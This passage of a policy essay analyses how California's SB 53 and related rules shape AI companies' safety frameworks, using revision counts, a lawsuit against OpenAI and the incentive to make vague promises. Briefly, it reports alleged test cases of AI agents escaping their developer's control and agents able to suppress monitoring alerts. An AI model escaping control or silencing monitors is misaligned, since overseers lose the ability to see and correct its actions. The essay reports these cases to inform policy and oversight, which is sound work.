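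The investigation may already have produced information that voluntary reporting did not. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but had made only 27 of them public. The court has not tested this allegation, and the two figures may rest on different definitions of an incident. If the allegation is right, the power to demand answers matters more than the size of any fine. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

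The federal government has given mixed signals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump set out a new self-regulatory framework for the companies, while the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up an inquiry into several of them (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Companies may therefore doubt how long the state laws will last, which would make those laws a weaker threat.

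### Have the laws changed what companies write?

Several companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that legal duties can at least get companies to produce documents. Mistral gives some reason to doubt that European law does more. It is based in the EU and has signed the Code, yet it came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. But the index relies heavily on public evidence, so a company gets little credit for what it shows only to a regulator.

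Zhu's study allows a rough comparison of revisions before and after SB 53 took effect. Companies failed to fully announce 60% of material changes in three earlier revisions and 67% in five later ones. This difference could easily be due to chance. Its standard error would be about 5 points even if all the changes were independent, and changes within one revision are not. The sample also includes Naver, a South Korean company that California's law may not cover. The comparison gives no sign that the duty to justify changes made those changes easier to see, but it cannot rule out a benefit.

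Zhu's counts of what companies changed, which include xAI's revisions, are a little more encouraging:

| | Revisions before 2026 | Revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 | 117 |
| Commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| Commitments added | 52 | 121 |

Before 2026, strengthened and new commitments were outnumbered by the others, 113 to 84. In 2026 they outnumbered the others, 166 to 117, but much of that improvement comes from Meta's revision, without which the 2026 totals would be 96 and 106. The counts also give every commitment equal weight.

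### Does the law reward saying less?

SB 53 may have the perverse effect of discouraging precise promises. A company can be fined for skipping a specific test it promised, but if it promised only "appropriate" testing, it can nearly always argue that it complied. The law requires a framework to address all ten subjects, but a company can describe its approach to a subject without committing itself to much.

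The good-faith exception does not solve this problem. It protects a company that made a reasonable but mistaken statement about its compliance, but does not expressly protect one that made an ambitious promise in good faith and then failed to keep it. The penalty does, however, depend on how serious the violation was.

Competition explains the weakened commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI at least as well as legal risk does. Anthropic dropped its broad promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had been working on the revision for about a year and gave other reasons for it. OpenAI had loosened its own rules in April 2025, before California passed the law.

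OpenAI promised the disputed risk tiers in a framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, so at first the law seems to have led it to make a more specific promise. But if OpenAI removes the tiers from its next version, that will be much better evidence that legal duties discourage precise promises.

Companies can also separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Zhu, the framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic withdrew the first three from the site that hosts them. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes but cannot check it against the originals. But the framework does go beyond the legal minimum, because in it Anthropic promised to publish a changelog as well as the justification that California requires.

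Having two documents could be useful if it lets a company set ambitious goals without fear of a fine, but it could also make it unclear which promises count. In its reply to the Midas Project, OpenAI relied on assessments it had made under its older framework, so a court may have to decide whether following one document excuses a company from following the other.

The lawsuit against OpenAI gives companies a more direct reason to say less. In the complaint, Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Safety researchers would want a company to disclose both, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed how the attorney general used them. California's law reduces this risk for incident reports and summaries of internal risks by exempting them from public records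 requests, but the attorney general can still act on what they contain.

Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to be vague by requiring some precise content, such as a named person with the power to stop a release and a stated test for each threshold. Independent audits alone could strengthen that incentive, because an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will find more broken promises if the framework is detailed. Audits in Illinois may therefore give companies another reason to keep their frameworks short.
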